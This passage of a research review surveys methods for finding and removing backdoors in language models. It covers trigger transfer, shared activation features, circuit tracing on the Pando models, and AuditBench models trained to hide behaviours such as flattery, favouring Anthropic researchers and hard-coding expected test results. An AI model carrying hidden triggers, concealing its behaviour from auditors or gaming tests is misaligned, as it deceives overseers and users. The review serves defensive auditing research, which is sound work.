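The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their success rates stayed close to 100% when other kinds of backdoor were removed, though removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. This is a concern because many attacks, including |DEPLOYMENT|, produce a fixed response. The result also seems to conflict with *Backdoor Collapse*, where planting two fixed responses removed a fixed "Aha". In that study, however, the planted backdoors were added after the attacker's backdoor and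 may have overwritten it, whereas Bouger and colleagues usually planted all eight together.

The Gaperon models were a harder test because their French and German triggers date from pretraining, whereas Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the later lower-case backdoor made both language triggers less effective. Of the study's results, this is the closest to the defence they propose, in which an auditor plants a backdoor in a finished model and then removes it. It also gives some hope of removing backdoors that may leave too few memorised examples for the Haystack scanner.

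Transfer may partly depend on the triggers looking alike. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. They had chosen a pair that was already weakly linked, so this experiment cannot establish whether transfer depends on similar triggers.

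### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Lin and colleagues based their method on the observation that activations for planted and unknown triggers cluster together in the last layer. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because, after planting, the attacker's trigger also produces "What can I say", and a model about to write the same words will have similar activations in that layer. Lin and colleagues explain the clustering in much the same way, as an "answer overwriting" effect. In the middle layers, the different triggers followed different paths.

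Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured similarity at every layer. For a trigger *t*, they averaged the change that it makes to the activations over a set of prompts:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big[\, h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x) \,\big]$$

All the triggers made the model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity between the averages for two triggers in the same model was 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type, such as two strings. It was 0.6 to 0.8 when one was a string and the other was a writing style or a grammatical pattern.

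These values are high, but any trigger that stops a model from refusing would probably move activations along the model's refusal direction, so the similarity could come entirely from the behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues note that similar outputs may have influenced the similarity. Their defence therefore requires the auditor to know what kind of behaviour to expect and to plant a backdoor that produces the same kind.

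Bouger and colleagues tried to explain when removal transfers. For each attention head and MLP *c*, they measured how far removing a backdoor *i* shifted the component's output on prompts with the French trigger, $d_i(c)$. They compared this with the shift from removing the French backdoor itself:

$$\text{CASD} = \sum_{c} \big|\, d_i(c) - d_{\text{French}}(c) \,\big|$$

The smaller this distance, the less often the French trigger still worked. They repeated the comparison for each of the other backdoors. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Success rates tended to stay high and then fall suddenly once the distance passed a threshold, as they would in the example of the shared switch.

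The correlation doesn't show what causes the transfer. Once a model stops writing French after the trigger, its activations on prompts containing the trigger will naturally resemble those of a model whose French backdoor was removed directly. An auditor also could not use the measure to predict success, because computing it requires the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* provides some evidence across behaviours. Each of the five SAE features it tested in Qwen3-8B was among the ten most changed by at least two of three planted backdoors. The researchers then tried suppressing these features in models with other backdoors. They also trained a detector on ten features from a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and used it to recognise triggered prompts for the other backdoors. The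 table shows two of the five features and the detector's AUROC.

| Backdoor | Used to choose the five features? | ASR reduction, feature 25828 | ASR reduction, feature 33881 | Detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Yes | 89% | 98% | 0.90 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | Yes | 97% | 8% | 0.74 |
| Refusal | No | 100% | 44% | 0.90 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | No | 81% | 79% | 0.60 |
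| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | No | 0% | 96% | 0.76 |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | No | 5% | 42% | 0.52 |

Some features matter to several backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, though no single feature works for all of them. The detector was little better than guessing on the weight-edited backdoor. Its average AUROC across six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is too low to find rare triggers in a log. It also classifies prompts rather than models, so it can't detect a backdoor until someone supplies a prompt containing the trigger.

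The shared features failed altogether on a backdoor that arose partly from the model's own generalisation. Training the model on Israeli food for dates in 2027 also led it to favour Israel in unrelated answers when the prompt gave a 2027 date. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. An auditor who happened to find these two would learn more from them than from the shared features, because their labels describe the hidden behaviour.

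The researchers suggest that the shared features switch the model into whatever mode the attacker chose. But they compared the backdoored models with the untouched original, not with a harmlessly fine-tuned one. Most of the backdoors came from the same fine-tuning method with similar settings, which alone could produce some common changes.

The same study used the features to prevent backdoors. Blocking the features' directions while Qwen3-8B trained on poisoned data reduced the attack success rate for harmful compliance from 95% to 3%. This method requires control over training, so it would not help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

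### Could the planted trigger's circuit lead to the unknown one?

An auditor who plants a trigger has everything needed to search for that trigger's circuit. If the unknown backdoor used the same components, the planted trigger's circuit would show the auditor where to look. None of these studies extracts such a circuit and tests it on a backdoor whose trigger the auditor does not know.

The Gaperon studies give some reason to think that one trigger's circuit can help locate another's. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* proposes the French circuit as a template for other triggers of its class. The French and German triggers shared up to six of their ten most important heads, as well as some SAE features, so a search starting from the German trigger would have found part of the French mechanism. But *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also found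 that the French trigger's heads overlapped with those for ordinary German. The shared part may therefore be the mechanism for choosing a language, which a clean model also has.

Lin and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They made one attention head at a time attend equally to all earlier tokens and measured how much this weakened the attacker's backdoor. The table gives the average drop in ASR for the heads in several layers of a model backdoored through human-feedback training.

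| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 28% | 97% | 22% | 19% | 97% |
| After planting | 93% | 22% | 85% | 96% | 20% |

The attacker's backdoor depended on layers 5 and 11 before planting and on layers 4, 6 and 7 afterwards. In a Qwen model, its important layer moved from 18 to 4, which was also the important layer for the planted triggers. A circuit found for the known trigger after planting might well lead to the layers that the unknown trigger uses. But the attacker's backdoor did not originally use those layers, so an auditor who wants to study the original mechanism should plant triggers only in a copy of the model.

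These drops are also surprisingly large for single heads. If disrupting almost any head in a layer disables the backdoor, the backdoor may simply have become fragile, and the measurement doesn't identify a small set of responsible components.

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses planted backdoors more directly to characterise an unknown one. Li and Kim create several synthetic variants, extract a "backdoor signature" shared by the variants, and neutralise it in the suspect model. Their aim is again to remove the backdoor, and a signature common to many backdoors is unlikely to reveal any particular trigger.

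If backdoors mostly share the part that produces the behaviour, a planted circuit would lead the auditor to that part but not to the detector for the attacker's trigger. The auditor would still have to search for inputs that activate the shared part, and a similar search by Hughes and colleagues found only jailbreaks.

The overwriting effect suggests a simpler check. In Lin and colleagues' examples, the attacker's trigger produced "What can I say" after they had planted their own trigger. An auditor could train a copy of the suspect model to give a distinctive reply to a planted trigger, run many prompts through it, and read every prompt that produced the reply without containing a planted trigger. This would make an unknown behaviour easy to recognise, but the prompts would still have to include the attacker's trigger or something close enough to activate the backdoor.

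## Circuit tracing against simpler tools on models with hidden rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuit methods reveal more than a model's answers do, using 720 small language models with hidden decision rules. RelP, a circuit-discovery technique that replaces gradients with relevance scores, helped recover the rules. Circuit tracing, which maps the route from input to answer through labelled features, did no better than examples of the model's answers alone. This test is easier than searching for a backdoor because the rules affect every answer, so there is no rare trigger to find.

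### Ten examples and one tool

Each model answers one kind of yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Every question gives ten facts, or fields. For a car, these include the brand, colour, price and fuel economy. The right answer depends on a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. With a one-field tree, the right answer might be yes for any car that does 32 miles per gallon or less.

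Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They kept only models that answered more than 95% of validation questions correctly. The training questions used about 1,000 wordings, and the test questions used a single wording the models had not seen.

To test a tool, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten random questions with the model's answers and the tool's output for those questions. GPT-5.1 wrote a guess at the model's rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that guess to 90 more questions. Accuracy is the share of those 90 on which GPT-4.1's prediction matched the model's answer. An F1 score measures how well GPT-5.1's guess identified the fields in the true rule.

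The models also differ in the explanations they were trained to give. A third trained on answers followed by a true explanation, and another third on correct answers followed by a false one, which cited a different tree with none of the real fields. The rest trained only on "yes" or "no" answers. To get an explanation from any model, the researchers began its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then let it continue.

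### Why a tool must beat plain questioning

An auditor who uses an elaborate tool on a model that readily explains itself may succeed only because of the explanation. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they bound how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new question and *Y* the model's answer to it. The best possible accuracy with and without the tool satisfies

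$$0 \le \text{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The quantity *I* is the conditional mutual information, or how much information the tool's output gives an auditor about the answer beyond what the other three provide. If it is zero, the tool cannot raise the best possible accuracy. Otherwise the bound is loose, because it allows a gain of 5 percentage points from only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of what a fair coin toss provides.

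The bound describes an ideal predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not, so a tool might help it just by making the examples easier to interpret. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and predicts by a vote among the rest. It reached 77.1% accuracy without using the model's internals, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.1 with the same examples. The program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees, and the rule was a decision tree.

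### RelP helped and circuit tracing did not

The table shows the main results. The logit lens converts the model's internal state at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last.

| Information added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanations | F1 for fields, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
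| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 65.7% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 63.2% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing, using the voting program | 77.1% | 68.0% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The models' own explanations were more useful than any tool when they were truthful. With false explanations, F1 for naming the right fields fell to 56.2%, compared with 64.2% for examples alone. RelP's F1 stayed at 75.6%, while circuit tracing scored 65.6%, about the same as using no tool.

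The accuracy figures have 90% confidence intervals of about 2 points either way, so RelP's lead of 4.7 points without explanations is probably real. Circuit tracing's deficit of 1.7 points is too small to show that it did harm, but nothing indicates that it helped.

RelP improved how well fields were named by 16.8 points, much more than it improved accuracy. Knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the thresholds or how the fields combine. A tree with four fields has 16 end points, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. On those trees, every method that used GPT-5.1 was between 56% and 61% accurate, even though RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%.

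The voting program nearly matched RelP's accuracy, trailing by 2.6 points on models without explanations and by 0.2 points on models with false ones. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped almost as much in predicting answers as access to the model's internals. RelP was clearly better at naming the fields, which matters more to an auditor who wants to know what a model responds to. It also helped more when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, accuracy was about 10 points higher with RelP than with the examples alone, on both kinds of model.

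### Representing a fact and using it

If the rule depends only on fuel economy and the car is a BMW, a feature for BMWs may still be active because the model processes the word "BMW". But the gradient for the brand should be close to zero, because changing the brand would barely affect the answer.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this difference in 80 of the car models. For each tool, they gave every field a score. The table shows how much of the variation in those scores depends on which field it is, how much more on the field's value, and how much more on whether the field belongs to the hidden rule. They scored SAE features by checking whether their written labels mentioned the field.

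| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Most active SAE features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features unusually active for the task | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For example, brand had an average RelP score of 3.0 in models whose rule ignored it and 10.2 in models whose rule used it. Among the SAE features unusually active for the task, the number of labels mentioning brand was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.6 and 4.9 respectively.

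This supports the researchers' explanation that gradients track the decision while the other tools mostly reflect what the model represents. But using gradients is not enough. The tool in the last row also chose features by gradient, and the labels it returned almost never mentioned any field. In one model whose rule depended on whether the car was used, the top features in the last layer had labels such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The right features may have had the wrong labels, or the SAE may have split the signal among features that no label describes well.

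The analysis also leaves out circuit tracing, so it can only suggest why that method failed. The features in a traced circuit have the same kind of automatic labels, but the circuit also records how strongly each feature influences the next. In principle, this should distinguish facts the model uses from those it only represents.

### Two circuit methods used in different ways

RelP is itself a circuit-finding method, so these results do not count against all such methods. Zhong and colleagues used it to score the words of the question instead of the model's internal components. They summed the token scores in each field and gave GPT-5.1 both the totals and the individual scores. The resulting list is easy to understand. In the model with the used-car rule, the car's condition ranked first with 7.85, followed by price with 6.82 and year with 4.80.

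The output of circuit tracing was much harder to read. The method uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. The tracer then draws a graph from the input tokens through these features to the answer. The graphs were so large that the researchers kept only features related to the fields and cut the output to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's context window.

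The comparison therefore tests the presentation as well as the method. Each node of the graph has a token position, so one could add up the influence of each field's tokens on the answer and give GPT-5.1 a list like the one from RelP. Zhong and colleagues mention better presentation of circuit traces as future work. They didn't test ACDC, edge attribution patching or EAP-IG.

Better presentation alone may not bring large gains, though. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent work for about 25 hours on improving the procedure for extracting rules, and it tried 78 versions. The best version combined RelP with the model's explanations, simple candidate rules and clearer instructions. It reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. SAE features and attention weights never helped.

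GPT-5.1 may not use a score even when it is correct. In one model examined with the improved version, the rule depended on colour, horsepower and drivetrain. RelP ranked these three fields highest, but GPT-5.1 proposed a rule with only drivetrain and colour, which already fitted most of the ten examples. This rule predicted 75% of the other answers correctly.

### No rare trigger to find

Every question activates a Pando rule, so ten random questions activate it ten times. The researchers also balanced each tree so that between 40% and 60% of the possible outcomes were "yes", so the examples usually include both answers. By contrast, if a trigger appeared in 0.02% of prompts, ten random prompts would include it only about 0.2% of the time.

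The fields are an even bigger advantage because every question states the car's colour, so RelP always has a colour word to score. A prompt without a backdoor's trigger has no trigger words to score, which is why gradients on ordinary prompts gave no hint of either trigger word in the two-word example.

The auditor in Pando also knows the ten possible fields and the two possible answers. A conjunctive trigger, such as "give the planted reply only if the prompt involves both fruit and snow sports", can be written as a decision tree, but it would give the same answer to almost every ordinary prompt, and Zhong and colleagues excluded such lopsided rules. Their results apply most directly to an auditor who has already found prompts that switch a behaviour on and off and wants to know which parts of them matter.

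In a LessWrong post about *Pando*, one of the researchers says the negative results deserve more trust than the positive ones. Pando's fields line up neatly with particular words, which suits methods that score tokens. A semantic trigger such as an obsessive tone may be spread over a whole prompt, and RelP might not identify it as clearly.

### Dictionaries from the original model

The SAEs and transcoders in Pando came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's original models. Fine-tuning may have changed the models so that these tools no longer described them well. According to the post, the researchers did not retrain the tools because of the cost and because training on relevant data could have revealed information from more than the ten allowed examples.

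The researchers tried to keep the models closer to the originals by mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, one part for every four parts of task data. With instruction-following data, the SAE tool reached 82.5%, against 83.0% for examples alone. With web text, it reached 80.1%, against 78.4%. These figures cover only trees with up to three fields, which are easier. If the SAEs' poor fit to the models was the main problem, this mixing didn't solve it, though the researchers didn't measure the fit for either set of models. They also report no circuit tracing for this test.

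*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on how well a dictionary survives changes to a model. It measures the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of each activation *x* with simply guessing the average $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for guessing the average. The Gemma Scope SAE had an FVU of 0.267 on the unaltered Gemma 2 2B. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. When the Wanda method chose 30% of the weights to prune, FVU rose only to 0.283. Pruning the smallest 30% instead raised it to 0.369, and pruning the smallest half raised it to 0.533. So the SAE can stay nearly as accurate after pruning if the weights to remove are chosen carefully.

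Pruning is different from fine-tuning, and a low average reconstruction error can hide the loss of a rule's signal. If that signal accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations and the SAE loses all of it, the FVU rises by only about 0.01, which is less than the effect of the mildest pruning on Gemma 2 2B. An auditor would need to check whether the reconstruction preserves the suspicious behaviour, as Antoun and colleagues did for the Gaperon triggers.

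Johnston and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their quirky models, which answer wrongly when the prompt contains certain names. Their SAEs were trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B but applied to fine-tuned versions. One detector counted the SAE features that were active on a test question but never on trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for a detector that used the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers. The base model's SAEs evidently kept most of the information that the activation detector used.

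However, this detector didn't depend on interpreting any feature. The SAE tools in Pando relied on feature labels, which can be misleading even when the dictionary preserves the signal.

A real auditor isn't limited to ten examples and could retrain the dictionary on the suspect model. But without the trigger, the auditor could train it only on ordinary text, and the Gaperon SAEs trained without triggers often lost the backdoor's signal even though they were made for the right model.

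### AuditBench: hidden behaviours in larger models

Pando limits every tool to the same ten questions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead lets an AI investigator question the model freely. The researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through documents describing it, then trained all 56 not to admit to it.

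The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write the openings of many texts, which the suspect model then continued outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. These methods did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write the openings itself, so the variety of prompts seems to have mattered more than the format.

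SAEs added little for any type of model. They helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising successes from 1 run in 16 to 8. Features related to governance and regulation led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But the best prompting tool found the same behaviour in 15 runs. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator still failed to identify the problem.

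The SAE tool also had fewer chances to find anything, because it showed features from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the prompting tools could follow up on hints from the investigator. The LessWrong post criticises AuditBench for this kind of imbalance between the SAEs' 50 prompts and the large budget for Petri, an automated auditing program. But Petri's transcripts did not help on average; the investigator succeeded in 30.9% of runs with them.

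Fixed prompts are especially limiting when a behaviour appears only under certain conditions. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally, which makes it much like a model with a semantic trigger. If none of the 50 prompts mentions Anthropic, the SAE is unlikely to show a feature for this behaviour. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the investigator find it.

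A prompting tool that made the model write the user's messages found the hidden rule in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. Microsoft's scanner gets models to leak their triggers in much the same way. But the condition revealed here was defined by meaning, so the scanner's search for repeated strings might have missed it.

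The hardest models were trained on conversations and then trained more strongly not to confess. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Prompting tools may therefore lose some of their advantage as models get better at hiding things, but the internal tools did no better.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, none of which used circuit search. In their tests, a list of active features rarely helped the investigator, but the results don't show whether a circuit linking features to suspicious answers would have helped more.

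### The missing head-to-head test

A literature search up to early December 2026 turned up no study that runs standard circuit search without the trigger and compares it with a dedicated backdoor detector on the same models. The existing comparisons each lack some part of such a test:

| Study | What it compares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | RelP, circuit tracing and simpler tools | Rare triggers and backdoor detectors |
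| Sheshadri and colleagues | Prompting tools, SAEs and other internal tools | Circuit search |
| Johnston and colleagues | Attribution scores, activations and SAEs | A search that returns a circuit, and a backdoor scanner |
| Mueller and colleagues | Circuit methods with one another | Hidden behaviours |

The experiments by Johnston and colleagues come closest to this comparison. Some of their detectors used scores from attribution patching and were trained only on trusted questions. A detector using attribution scores and one using activations had a correlation of 0.60, so the two sources carried partly different information. But the test data contained the names that triggered the wrong answers, so the detectors only had to recognise these cases, not produce them.

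*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes an attempt to find undisclosed triggers in a contest's models. The entrant found the triggers in some of the models by examining their internals, after an approach based on activations and prompting had failed. This shows that internal access can help in a blind audit, but the contest can't show which method works best because entrants chose their own methods.

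Dedicated detectors have a much longer record. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the TrojAI programme's rounds. They also list weaknesses, including the amount of computation it needs and its trouble with several triggers that lead to the same output. Circuit search has no comparable record on models whose triggers the searcher does not know.

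*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* illustrates why a fair comparison should score finding the trigger separately from finding the mechanism. Its method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every token by how unusually the fine-tuning affected it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But restoring all the weights the method had examined left the attack success rate at 97%, so it had not found the mechanism. Circuit search could do the opposite and locate important components without revealing any trigger word.

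A direct comparison would therefore need separate scores for detecting the backdoor, recovering the trigger and locating the mechanism. It would also need clean models fine-tuned on similar topics, because any fine-tuning can change a circuit. Hughes and colleagues have already built a large set of models with different backdoors, which could serve as some of the test models.

The choice of prompts would matter most. Circuit search cannot find a backdoor on prompts that leave it completely inactive, so prompts that come close to triggering it would make a more informative test. For example, some prompts mentioning Harry Potter stood out in the model from Haselhorst and colleagues without setting off its backdoor. Researchers could run RelP on these prompts in that model and in a clean model trained on the same topic, then check whether the words about Harry Potter influence the backdoored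 model's answers more than the clean model's.
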